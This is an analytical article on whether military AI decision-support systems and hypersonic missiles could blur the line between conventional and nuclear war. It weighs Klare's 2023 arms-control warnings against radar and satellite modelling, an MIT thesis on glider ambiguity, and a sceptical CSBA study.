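# How AI and hypersonic missiles could blur the line between conventional and nuclear conflict

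## What separates a conventional attack from a nuclear one?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All nine also have conventional forces, which fight with ordinary explosives, and several have fought conventional wars since 1945. None has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August of that year. Analysts use the term "nuclear threshold" for the point at which a conflict passes from conventional to nuclear weapons.

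Fear of retaliation explains much of that record. It has also helped that governments could usually tell whether an attack, or a rival's preparation for one, was nuclear. Klare (2023), in *Assessing the Dangers*, a report for the Arms Control Association, warned that artificial intelligence (AI) and hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, could blur that distinction. Judging this warning requires knowing how a government tells the two kinds of attack apart and how many minutes it has to do so.

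### The clues available before impact

The threshold for using nuclear weapons differs between states. In a 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer attribute the differences to declared policy, the make-up and readiness of nuclear forces, command arrangements and doctrine. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Russia and the United States reserve the right to do so against a broad range of threats, including non-nuclear ones. Either could therefore respond with nuclear weapons to an attack it knew was conventional. The warnings about new technology mostly concern a government that does not know what kind of weapon is coming, or what the attack is a prelude to.

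*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study of American launch procedure, points out that early-warning systems cannot distinguish a nuclear warhead from a conventional one on a missile that can carry either. Officers have to infer which it is from the circumstances.

The type of missile helps identify the warhead when a state arms that type with only one kind. The United States puts only nuclear warheads on its Minuteman III, a long-range missile based in silos, so a Minuteman in flight would leave little doubt. Russia's short-range Iskander system is dual-capable, meaning it can carry either kind of warhead, so identifying an Iskander doesn't reveal which kind it is carrying. The launch site may also help. According to *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020), China appears to run separate brigades, in separate places, for its nuclear and conventional missiles,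 while Russia appears to separate few of its own. Even China's separation may stop helping in a crisis, because brigades that leave their garrisons can end up in overlapping areas.

A missile's apparent target is also informative if the missile is ballistic. A ballistic missile's engines burn for the first few minutes, then it coasts and falls, so a radar that has measured part of its path can estimate where it will land. A warhead falling towards a field of missile silos suggests a very different kind of attack from one falling towards an airstrip near the front.

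Another clue is the number of weapons. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to fire a great many at once, since a handful would leave the victim able to retaliate. The alarms in the Soviet warning system reflected this reasoning, with separate categories for "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch". The last clue is whether the two states are at war, in a crisis or at peace.

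These clues mattered on the night of 26 September 1983, when the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported several missiles on their way from the United States. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs the evidence available to the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the visual picture from the satellites did not show a launch. Petrov also reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense autumn, that a real one would involve more than a few missiles, and that the system was new and known for false alarms. He reported the alarm as false. Investigators later blamed software that had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Podvig doubts the popular account in which Petrov averted a nuclear war, because the higher command centres would probably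 have reached the same conclusion and had further steps to go through before any launch.

In January 1995 the clues wrongly suggested an attack. Norway launched a research rocket towards the North Pole, much larger than any it had fired from that site before. It had given notice, but the notice apparently never reached the Russian radar operators, and by all indications the warning system raised an alarm. Petrov's judgement about how a nuclear war would begin did much to reassure him, but such judgement depends on background facts that may be missing.

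### From launch to decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, links, command posts and procedures that leaders use to receive warning and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) count more than 250 components in the American system, which grew piecemeal from the 1950s. The system must ensure that crews can always carry out a president's launch order and that no weapon ever detonates without one, two requirements that are in tension.

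The American warning sequence begins when infrared satellites detect the exhaust plume of a large rocket, which they can do within minutes of a launch anywhere on Earth. Ground stations pass the data to three headquarters: the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, Strategic Command in Nebraska and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Officers there weigh the data against other intelligence and the state of relations with the country that launched, then report how confident they are that an attack is under way. If their confidence is high enough, they set up an emergency conference and bring in increasingly senior people. In a massive surprise attack, they would bring in the president at once.

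The next warning comes from five large ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, with a range of about 3,000 miles. By Knight-Boyle's account, they could detect an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started. They track the missile itself, while the satellites detect only its flame. The American system compares two sources that rely on different physics, so that a fault in one, such as a satellite registering sunlight as a rocket launch, should not appear in the other. Officials call this "dual phenomenology", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3, a briefing paper for members of Congress.

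The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. He may consult whom he likes, but he needs nobody's consent. Advisers would brief him on how likely nuclear weapons are to achieve American objectives and, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, on the diplomatic, strategic and legal implications. An aide who is always with him carries a book of ready-made strike options. Experts estimate that he would have less than ten minutes to decide, since an ICBM can reach the United States in under thirty. If he orders a strike, the Pentagon's command centre can send the order in about a minute. Land-based missiles can launch two minutes after crews receive it and submarine missiles about fifteen minutes after, and nobody can recall them once they are launched.

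Satellites detect signs of an attack several minutes before radars can confirm it, and Knight-Boyle notes that a president under this pressure might act in between. That would be an extreme case of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect signs of an attack but before it arrives. The argument for keeping the option is that silos are in fixed, known locations, so missiles still inside them when the warheads land may be lost.

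Soviet planners chose a slower procedure. According to Podvig, when the General Staff received a validated alarm, it set up a call among the political and military leaders. They could then send a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch any missiles. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Russia's published doctrine now seems to allow a faster response. Since 2020 it has permitted nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of "air and space attack means", which can include aircraft and cruise missiles. Podvig suspects that the wording may serve to keep attackers uncertain and that the older procedure is still in place.

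Acton wrote in 2020 that only Russia and the United States could launch a nuclear response before incoming weapons detonated. For the other seven nuclear powers, a mistake about a missile in flight would matter less, because the explosion would reveal the mistake before they could respond.

### Why a state might fire first, and three ways to escalate

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. It depends heavily on what each side expects to have left after an attack. Podvig cites one Soviet document in which only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers were assumed to survive an American strike, still enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that believes such a figure can wait to see whether an alarm is real.

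Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that direct them. If one side thinks its rival could destroy nearly all of its own nuclear weapons in a single blow, it has a reason to disperse them early, fire on warning or even strike first rather than wait. Conventional weapons can create the same fear if they are accurate enough and can find their targets.

Chernavskikh and Palayer follow the usual division of nuclear escalation into three kinds. One is deliberate escalation, which a state intends. For example, a government whose army is collapsing might fire one nuclear weapon at the invader's main supply port, hoping to frighten the invader into a ceasefire, because it has decided that holding back would be worse.

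Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately does something that it does not expect the other to see as crossing a threshold. For example, an air force might bomb a radar because it directs anti-aircraft missiles. If the same radar also watches for nuclear attack, its owners might conclude that the attacker is blinding them before a nuclear strike. Analysts call this sharing of equipment between nuclear and conventional forces entanglement.

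Accidental escalation comes from a mistaken or unauthorised act. For example, a missile crew on exercise might enter a live code instead of a practice one, sending a conventional missile into a neighbour's submarine base. The neighbour might mistake this for the start of a war and respond with a nuclear weapon.

A conventional strike that the defender mistakes for a nuclear one is a case of inadvertent escalation, and people arguably worry about such cases too much. According to an analysis from the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2024), truly inadvertent wars are rare, and few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation. This record is somewhat reassuring about how wars start, but it is a weaker guide to what happens inside a large war between two nuclear powers, because there has never been one.

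### Two kinds of hypersonic missile

The novelty of a hypersonic glider is its ability to change course on the way to its target, which matters more than its speed. "Hypersonic" means faster than Mach 5, which is five times the speed of sound, or about a mile a second. Ballistic missiles of medium and longer range have exceeded that speed for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on boost-glide weapons explains that a hypersonic glider would reach its target no faster than a ballistic warhead.

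A hypersonic glide vehicle is an unpowered warhead carrier that a rocket releases in the upper atmosphere, where it glides and manoeuvres above Mach 5. Infrared satellites would probably detect the rocket's launch as they would any other. They could not predict the glider's path after release, so its apparent target, one of the better clues to whether an attack is nuclear, would be much less certain. Russia activated Avangard, a nuclear-armed glider launched by a long-range missile, in December 2019. China's DF-17 has a range of 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres, and Klare classes its glider as able to carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The United States has no known programme for nuclear gliders.

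A hypersonic cruise missile has its own engine, usually a scramjet, which burns fuel in air taken in at very high speed. It stays in the atmosphere for the whole flight. Russia's Tsirkon is the usual example. Hypersonic cruise missiles and glide vehicles both fly lower than a ballistic missile does in mid-flight, so they come over a ground radar's horizon later.

Not every weapon that governments call hypersonic fits the definition. IGCC's *What New Russian Nuclear Weapons Mean*, from a University of California research institute, questions whether Russia's air-launched Kinzhal belongs in the category, because it follows a predictable ballistic path and there is some dispute about whether it holds Mach 5 throughout its flight. But all of these weapons are much faster than ordinary cruise missiles or bombers, and a strike that once took hours to arrive can now take minutes. That difference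 matters more than how their speed compares with that of ICBMs.

### Four military uses of AI

"Military AI" covers very different kinds of software. The uses relevant to nuclear risk are recognising objects in sensor data, combining data from many sources, proposing options to commanders and guiding weapons.

Machine-learning classifiers do most of the recognition. Engineers train a classifier on many labelled examples, and it then assigns each new input to one of a fixed set of categories, with a score. It might label a shape in a satellite image as a missile launcher, or a flash as a rocket rather than a sunlit cloud. The Soviet software behind the 1983 alarm also had to distinguish rockets from sunlit clouds, but it didn't use machine learning. Weapon guidance uses classifiers too. A drone that has lost its radio link can use one to check whether an object on its camera matches the category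 it has orders to attack, while separate control software steers.

Militaries use the term decision-support system for any software that gathers data, interprets it or proposes options for a human who decides. Some of this software uses language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can use that ability to answer questions, summarise intelligence or draft several courses of action with arguments for each. Other programs, such as one that matches available weapons to a list of targets, may use only optimisation. To fuse data from different sources, statistical methods combine radar tracks, classifiers label them, and language models can add information from written reports. These categories overlap, because current general-purpose models take images as well as text.

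A classifier errs by mislabeling something, often because the scene differs from its training examples. A language model can hallucinate, meaning it produces a fluent, well-argued account of something that never happened. An officer with the original image can look at it and disagree with a label, but checking a page of plausible reasoning takes time that a missile alert may not allow. Users of both kinds of program are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately.

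These risks exist even if no computer has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, said that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop. Chernavskikh and Palayer examine AI outside nuclear forces, where it can shorten the time for a decision or push a commander towards acting, and so bring on a crisis in which a president has to decide whether to launch.

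## What did arms-control analysts warn of in 2023?

Klare's February 2023 report for the Arms Control Association covers autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons and automated systems for battlefield decisions. The Association campaigns for arms control, and Klare wrote that he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of these technologies because Congress and the press had focused far more on their benefits. The project began with an exchange at Georgetown University in September 2019. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, had spent half an hour praising the military uses of AI. Klare asked whether he had any doubts about using it in nuclear command, and Shanahan replied that this was the one area that gave him pause.

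The report contains two arguments that new conventional technology could lead to nuclear war. One is about the targets that hypersonic missiles would hit, and the other is about the software that commanders might adopt to keep up with the missiles.

### From a destroyed radar to a nuclear launch

The first argument begins with why armed forces want hypersonic missiles. Russia and China have lined their borders and coasts with air-defence batteries and missiles that can hit bases and approaching ships. An American force trying to get past these weapons would want to destroy some of them before their crews could move or hide them. Lieutenant General Neil Thurgood, who directed an Army office for new weapons, said in 2020 that hypersonic missiles would create "lines of penetration" for the forces behind them. Klare infers that commanders would fire them in the opening hours of a war, at radars,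 fighter bases and command posts.

Because of entanglement, the country that owns those radars and command posts might take the attack for the prelude to a nuclear first strike. Klare fears that it would then fire its own nuclear weapons while it still had them. This could happen even if the defender knew that conventional explosives had destroyed the radar, because it could still be wrong about what was coming next. Klare calls this "target ambiguity".

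Warhead ambiguity is a separate problem, in which a defender cannot tell whether an incoming missile is nuclear or conventional. Klare expects that a defender with only minutes to decide would assume it is nuclear. Congress refused to fund conventional gliders on intercontinental missiles because of this risk, which helped to push the Pentagon towards medium-range weapons.

Klare thinks the danger is greatest when the target is a dual-capable mobile launcher. Launchers are hard to find once they disperse, so an attacker would want to hit them early. But their owner may also rely on them for nuclear retaliation, so an attacker who only wanted to protect its air bases could begin to disarm a nuclear power.

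Cyberattacks could set off the same sequence. An intruder who disables an army's communications may also disable those of the nuclear forces if the two share links. Malicious code could do harm even if nobody activated it, because a government that discovered it might stop trusting its own warning system and assume the worst about the next ambiguous signal. Klare also cites the Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which included attacks on American nuclear command among the non-nuclear attacks that the United States should be able to deter with nuclear options. But a president who carried out that threat would be escalating deliberately, not because of a misunderstanding.

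### The pull towards automation

The second argument is that the same missiles, by shortening flight times as sensors multiply, leave commanders with more information to absorb and less time to absorb it. Klare expects commanders to turn to decision-support systems, first to condense the data and later to rank possible responses. Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, had gone further in 2019, arguing that the United States might need a system that could detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the nuclear forces, based on choices leaders had made in advance. Shanahan replied that the country did not need one.

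Klare describes several ways such software could go wrong. It may malfunction in ways its makers did not foresee. An enemy may feed it deceptive inputs or hack into it. It may also misjudge what it detects. For example, it might mistake a routine troop rotation for preparations for an attack, when an analyst who follows the politics might recognise the movement as routine. Because the only nuclear attacks in history are the two of August 1945, engineers have to train it on war games and simulations, which may be poor guides to how leaders would behave. Automation bias might affect an exhausted president as much as a junior officer.

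Errors could also compound if both sides automated. Klare takes the idea of a "flash war" from Paul Scharre, an analyst at CNAS, who compared it to the stock-market crash of May 2010, when share prices collapsed within minutes. One side's software might classify an ambiguous movement as preparation for an attack and trigger precautions. The other side's software might then classify those precautions the same way and trigger its own, continuing the cycle.

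Klare reports that Russia and China are automating as well. By the early 2000s, China's missile forces had a command system that could transmit orders and combine intelligence automatically. Russia still has Perimeter, a Soviet system built in case an American strike killed the leadership. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and received no signal from Moscow, it would alert launch officers, who could retaliate without further orders. Perimeter is a weak example of the danger Klare has in mind, since it responds to explosions and does not predict an enemy's plans.

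The discussion of software is also out of date. In the original 2020 version of this chapter, Klare stated flatly that machines cannot assess intent or context. Language models can now process political reporting alongside sensor data, so they can take context into account. They may still assess it badly, and the shortage of real cases to learn from is as severe as it was in 2020.

### JADC2, then and since

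Klare's main example of automation is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a programme the Pentagon set up in 2019 to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services. If an Air Force plane detected a cruise missile, software would identify it, work out which weapon could best stop it, perhaps an Army gun, and present that option to a commander. In a test in September 2020, processors in the Air Force's part of the programme interpreted data on a mock cruise missile, selected a response and directed a howitzer to fire.

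Klare claims that JADC2 would eventually connect to nuclear command, and this is the important claim for nuclear risk. He cites General John Hyten, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former head of Strategic Command, who said in 2020 that nuclear command would "operate in significant elements of JADC2". He also cites Admiral Charles Richard, who told senators in March 2022, as head of Strategic Command, that the two systems had to overlap "to a great extent".

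Neither statement shows that software built for conventional war would judge nuclear threats. Hyten added that some nuclear elements would have to stay separate, and shared communications links might account for much of the overlap. Klare goes further and suggests that data from a conventional war could flow automatically into the nuclear system, change its assessment of the threat and raise the alert level. The worry is reasonable, but Klare presents it only as a possibility and cites no design that would work this way.

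JADC2 was still mostly plans when the report came out. A month earlier, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had described JADC2 as a long-term effort in its review, *Battle Management* (2023). The Air Force had not yet delivered any capabilities, according to Defense One's *Air Force 'Needs to Do More' to Address JADC2 Concerns, GAO Says* (2023).

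JADC2 became CJADC2 later that year. Demarest explained in *Why ‘JADC2’ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials* (2023) that the added C, for "Combined", signals that American forces fight alongside allies. In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defence, announced that a first version of CJADC2 was working (Demarest, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*, 2024).

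Fourteen months later, GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) reported that the services were still pursuing their projects largely in isolation and without clear goals, six years after the effort began. GAO expected this approach to deliver capability much more slowly, "if at all". It also noted that CJADC2 is "not itself a system" but a concept for connecting systems that the services own.

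The services have continued to buy their own command software. In October 2026 the Army awarded the defence company Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend a network called Next Generation Command and Control, which runs on Anduril's Lattice software, to more units (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). It remains unclear whether any such conventional system now feeds into nuclear command as Hyten and Richard expected.

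Klare seems to have overestimated how fast this danger would arrive. The report describes a network of computers that would gradually merge with its nuclear counterpart. Two years later, the military services had separate projects under one name. Separate projects are less likely to pass a false alarm from a conventional battle directly to nuclear warning systems, although the Pentagon still aims to connect everything.

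### A second report from the same organisation

In May 2023 the Arms Control Association published another report on the subject, *Arms Control Tomorrow* (Bugos, 2023). It examined six technologies, adding drones and anti-satellite weapons to Klare's list and treating military AI more broadly. Much of the report lists remedies. Its analysis of risk comes from five online workshops in 2021 and 2022, each with 12 to 20 participants, including former officials, policy analysts and technical experts. Bugos grouped the worries they raised most often under four headings: a faster pace of conflict, more uncertainty, a smaller human role and arms racing.

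Bugos agrees with Klare on the main mechanisms. A defender with less time and more data may assume the worst, not know what a missile carries or where it is aimed, and leave too much of the judgement to machines. Bugos is more careful about how much the new weapons matter, and quotes General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who said in May 2022 that Russia's Kinzhal missiles had produced no "game-changing effects" in Ukraine. Milley was talking about military usefulness, and because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, Russian strikes there cannot show how a nuclear power would react to being hit.

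The workshop participants worried more about short- and medium-range hypersonic missiles, for example in a clash between Russia and NATO in Europe, than about gliders on intercontinental missiles. Bugos also says more about the possibility that AI-assisted surveillance could find mobile launchers and submarines that depend on hiding. A state that feared this would have a reason to fire early even if nobody had interfered with its radars. But Bugos acknowledges that the same technologies could make nuclear war less likely by improving early warning and treaty verification. Officers might also distrust a machine that was right, an error Klare does not discuss.

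The agreement between the two reports is weak confirmation because they are not independent. Bugos advised Klare on the text of his report and compiled its tables of hypersonic weapons, and the European Leadership Network, a think-tank, supported both projects. When Bugos quotes an unnamed analyst on the danger of a "flash war", the endnote cites an article by Klare. The workshops add other people's judgement, but how often experts mention a risk measures their concern and is little evidence of how likely the risk is.

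### How strong is the evidence?

The arguments in Klare's report are older than the report itself, since each chapter began as an article in the Association's magazine. The overview dates from December 2018, the chapters on hypersonic and cyber weapons from June and November 2019, and the one on automation from April 2020. Klare then added newer budget figures and events from the war in Ukraine.

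Klare's evidence is strongest on what armed forces intend. Budget requests, strategy papers and officers' statements show that the United States wanted to hit defended targets early and to speed up its decisions with AI. Klare offers much less evidence on how a country under attack would respond, relying on other analysts' judgement, especially Acton's on entanglement, and on scenarios that are "easy to imagine". Klare cites no war game in which players fired nuclear weapons after such a strike, and no real case of a government mistaking a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. He also gives no estimate of probability.

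Klare is wrong that a glider can cover 2,000 miles in five minutes, the shortest time he gives defenders to assess an attack. That would require a speed of about 10.7 kilometres a second, faster than a satellite in low orbit. The flight would take about 33 minutes at Mach 5 and about 17 at Mach 10, the top speed that Klare's own table gives for China's DF-17. At those speeds, a missile covers only 300 to 600 miles in five minutes. Such distances would be common in a war over the Baltic states or Taiwan, so the mistake does not invalidate his argument. But it means that the most extreme time pressure is limited to shorter-range missiles, which also worried Bugos's participants most.

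Both reports use Petrov's false alarm of 1983 to show that a human can stop a war that a machine might have started. Bugos writes that Petrov's superiors would probably have retaliated if he had passed the warning on. Podvig's reconstruction makes that doubtful, because the higher command centres had their own checks and would probably also have concluded that the alarm was false.

### What has to be true

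Klare concedes that no major power is likely to start a nuclear exchange, knowing what retaliation would do to its own country. The first argument therefore needs a government that believes a nuclear attack is already on its way. It depends on five premises about how a war would go:

1. One nuclear power attacks another's radars, command posts or mobile launchers early in a conventional war. American planning makes this plausible, but a president who understood the danger could take such targets off the list.
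2. Some of those targets also serve nuclear forces, and the damage is serious enough for the defender to notice a loss of warning, control or weapons.
3. The defender reads the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. It would have other clues to weigh, including the fact that a conventional war, which could explain the attack, was already under way.
4. Its leaders believe that waiting would cost them the ability to retaliate. A state with submarines at sea or well-hidden launchers has less reason to think so.
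5. They fire on that belief, without waiting for sensors to report a large missile launch or for a nuclear explosion.

All five premises have to hold in the same war, so the risk is smaller than any one of them suggests. If, purely for illustration, each had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the sequence would end in nuclear use in one such war out of 32. That would still be alarming, and a cyberattack or a misidentified warhead could lead to nuclear use by another route. But the estimate depends heavily on the later premises, for which Klare offers the least evidence. If the fifth had a one-in-20 chance of holding, the total would fall to one war in 320.

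The second argument needs fewer steps. Armed forces would first have to give software a role in judging whether a nuclear attack is coming, or let conventional systems inform that judgement. The software would then have to raise a false alarm, either through its own error or because an enemy had deceived or hacked it, and the people in charge would have to fail to catch the mistake in time. This could happen without hypersonic missiles, although a short flight time would make people more likely to miss the mistake.

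Klare also has to show that the new technology makes a difference. Ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and stealth aircraft could already destroy a radar on the first night of a war. If the defender would react to those weapons as it would to a hypersonic missile, the danger comes from using the same radar for nuclear and conventional functions, and banning hypersonic missiles would do little to reduce it.

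## What do hypersonic missiles do that ballistic missiles do not?

A hypersonic glider and a ballistic missile take about the same time to cover 2,000 kilometres, but the glider flies much lower and can change course. Radar therefore detects it later, and the defender learns its target later. The effect on nuclear risk depends on how many minutes of warning the defender loses and how well other sensors make up for them.

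### Speed and height

*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) compares hypersonic gliders with ballistic missiles over intercontinental distances. It models a glider based on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle, and a ballistic warhead of equal weight, launched on identical rockets so that any difference in arrival time came from the flight path.

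In one model, the rocket throws the glider above the atmosphere. The glider falls back, pulls out of its dive and starts to glide about ten minutes after launch. By then it is 3,100 kilometres from the launch site, 49 kilometres up and moving at 6.1 kilometres a second. Air resistance then slows it all the way to the target, because producing lift also produces drag. A glider that starts gliding at 6 kilometres a second loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometres, and it sinks as it slows because it needs denser air to hold it up.

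A ballistic warhead avoids most of this drag by leaving the atmosphere. But its usual path climbs more than 1,000 kilometres, which takes extra time, so the glider arrives slightly sooner. A ballistic missile fired on a flatter path, known as a depressed trajectory, arrives before the glider, and its lead grows with distance. Tracy and Wright conclude that gliders do not shorten the time a nuclear attack would take to travel between the United States, Russia and China.

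### How much warning radar gives

Radar cannot see through the Earth, so a missile's height limits how far away a ground radar can detect it. For a radar at sea level and a missile at height h, the greatest distance, measured along the ground, is

d = R arccos(R / (R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, and the angle is in radians. For a glider at 40 kilometres, R / (R + h) is 6,371 / 6,411, or 0.9938. The arccosine of that is 0.112, which gives a distance of about 710 kilometres. At 3 kilometres a second, roughly Mach 10, the glider would reach a target beside the radar in just under four minutes.

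A ballistic missile on the most fuel-efficient path to a target 2,000 kilometres away climbs to about 460 kilometres and lands eleven to twelve minutes after launch. It rises above the horizon of a radar at the target in less than two minutes, and the radar can then track it for the remaining ten.

The same formula gives a surprising result for ordinary cruise missiles, which fly slower than sound and close to the ground:

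| Missile | Assumed height | Assumed speed | Distance when it clears the horizon | Time left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cruise missile | 50 m | 0.25 km/s | 25 km | under 2 minutes |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | 25 km | 1.8 km/s | 560 km | about 5 minutes |
| Hypersonic glider | 40 km | 3 km/s | 710 km | about 4 minutes |
| Ballistic missile, 2,000 km range | up to 460 km | varies | 1,700 km | about 10 minutes |

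These figures assume a radar powerful enough to detect targets out to its horizon, and they ignore how air slightly bends radar beams. Radars on aircraft or nearer the launch site would add warning time. Nuclear powers have also lived for decades with cruise missiles that give less warning on ground radar than any hypersonic missile, although cruise missiles fired from long range take hours to arrive.

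### What satellites can see

Infrared satellites can detect the launch of either kind of missile, so a defender that has them would get about eleven minutes' warning of either in the 2,000-kilometre example. Radar could confirm the satellite's report within about two minutes for the ballistic missile, but only after about seven for the glider. Knight-Boyle worried that a president might act before radar confirmed the satellite's report, and a glider lengthens that wait.

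Satellites may also be able to follow the glider itself. Friction with the air heats much of its surface to more than 1,000 kelvin, while a ballistic warhead coasting through space usually stays below 300. Tracy and Wright calculated how brightly the glider would shine in the infrared and compared this with what American satellites can detect. The older type, which the United States first deployed in the 1970s, could detect a glider with an initial speed of 6 kilometres a second for the first 19 minutes of its glide, about three-quarters of its maximum range. The newer type could probably detect it for almost the whole glide. Little information about the newer sensors is public, so that estimate is based on a 2004 study of what similar ones could do.

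The result is less reassuring for shorter-range weapons. In the model, the older satellites can no longer detect the glider once it slows to 3.5 kilometres a second, so the glider in the radar example, at 3 kilometres a second, would be too dim for them from the start. The newer satellites should still detect it. A smaller glider would be even dimmer.

Shooting down a glider requires more precise tracking than warning of its approach. The United States is developing tracking satellites that fly in lower orbits than its warning satellites. It launched two prototypes, called the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor, in February 2024. Russia has had warning satellites since the 1970s, and Tracy and Wright reported in 2021 that China was developing its own with Russian help. The other nuclear powers have no comparable networks, though American allies can use American data.

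### Where the missile is going

Destination ambiguity is a defender's uncertainty about where an incoming missile will land. It lasts longer with a glider than with a ballistic missile, and how long depends mostly on the glider's speed. To turn, a glider rolls so that part of its lift pulls it sideways. This leaves less lift to hold it up, so it sinks and slows sooner.

Tracy and Wright's equations imply that a glider starting at 6 kilometres a second could land more than 2,000 kilometres to either side of its original heading, or about 7,000 kilometres straight ahead. Once it has slowed to 3.5 kilometres a second, it can veer only hundreds of kilometres. At 1.6 kilometres a second, it can go at most 200 kilometres sideways and 400 forward, so the area where it could land is about the size of Pennsylvania.

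When the glider in the radar example first appears on a screen, four minutes from impact, it could still be heading for either of two targets a few hundred kilometres apart, such as an airfield and a missile base.

*Conventional Precision-Guided Hypersonic Weapons*, Eli Sanchez's May 2024 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined whether this uncertainty could plausibly lead to nuclear war. Sanchez said in *Eli Sanchez*, a profile by his department, MIT NSE, that most earlier claims that hypersonic weapons are destabilising had been speculative. He modelled the flights of gliders with different properties and measured the area of ambiguity for each.

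The thesis considers several ways a government could misread a conventional attack. It might mistake a strike on its conventional forces for one on its nuclear weapons, or for a decapitating strike, meaning an attempt to kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces. A neighbouring country might also think that it was the target. For example, a glider on its way to North Korea might pass close enough to China or Russia to alarm either.

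Sanchez found such mistakes "highly plausible in many scenarios" if the defender cannot reliably detect and track incoming gliders. But if it can detect them at least near its most valuable sites, such as nuclear bases and the seat of government, the risk of inadvertent escalation "may be very low in most cases". The defender can lose track of a glider for part of its flight, as long as it can see, before it has to decide how to respond, that nothing is approaching the sites whose loss would cripple its ability to retaliate. Sanchez judged that the leading nuclear powers could readily build this coverage.

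The exception is a glider travelling at about Mach 15 or more. Even with good coverage, leaders who thought it might be nuclear could mistake it for a decapitating strike. This may be because they would have so little warning. By the horizon formula, a glider at that speed and a height of 45 kilometres would reach a radar in the capital less than three minutes after clearing the radar's horizon. Sanchez therefore recommended that states keep all hypersonic weapons away from rivals' capitals, arm them only with conventional warheads, and not use gliders faster than Mach 15 for conventional war.

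This is the most direct test of destination ambiguity so far, and it considerably weakens the general warning. But the reassurance depends on sensors working throughout the war, and Klare expects radars to be among an attacker's first targets. Each radar lost makes it harder for the defender to see that the next missile is not heading for its nuclear forces. The thesis also concerns what a government could know in time, and a frightened government might misread that information.

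In the other half of the thesis, Sanchez calculated that conventional gliders might match nuclear ballistic missiles at destroying missile silos if they reached the accuracy the United States is aiming for. With the accuracy already shown in tests, they might still do so, but only by flying in a way that left them very exposed to missile defences. *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons* (2025) reached the same conclusion about accurate gliders. It also noted that the United States has argued that such weapons fall outside the limits of New START, its nuclear treaty with Russia, because they do not follow a ballistic path for most of their flight. If a glider is heading for a silo it can destroy, better tracking will only confirm the defender's fears. For this reason, Sanchez wanted arms control treaties to limit conventional gliders of intercontinental range.

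### The case that little has changed

The most detailed sceptical study is *Speeding Toward Instability?*, published in May 2023 by Montgomery and Yoshihara of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute. They object to arguments that assume nuclear war follows from a weapon's features. An uncertain target, an unknown warhead and a late warning are worrying in the abstract, but they argue that a rational government would respond with nuclear weapons only if it thought it was about to lose its ability to retaliate, or needed to limit the damage from further strikes. Very short warning might even paralyse leaders instead of provoking them.

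They then examine three ways in which hypersonic weapons could bring the United States and China to nuclear war:

- American conventional strikes could damage China's nuclear forces so badly that its leaders felt they had to use what was left. Montgomery and Yoshihara reply that China's growing arsenal should make it confident of surviving such an attack.
- Chinese conventional strikes could cripple American forces in the western Pacific, leaving nuclear weapons as Washington's only defence. Their answer is that a less vulnerable Chinese arsenal would free the United States to hit more conventional targets without fear of escalation, so it could fight better without nuclear weapons.
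- Chinese nuclear gliders could strike American command posts with little warning, opening the way for a larger attack. The authors doubt that China would have enough weapons both to cut off the leadership and to destroy the American arsenal.

All three answers depend on the size of China's nuclear force. In the estimates Montgomery and Yoshihara used, China had about 350 deliverable warheads, against about 1,550 that the United States had deployed on long-range missiles and bombers. China's arsenal has grown since then, which helps their argument. But China's leaders also have to believe that the arsenal would survive an attack, and the study cites a decade of Chinese writing that treats American conventional precision weapons as a major threat to it. Montgomery and Yoshihara also acknowledge that China carries its most survivable nuclear missiles on mobile launchers similar to those for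 the conventional missiles that American commanders would want to destroy.

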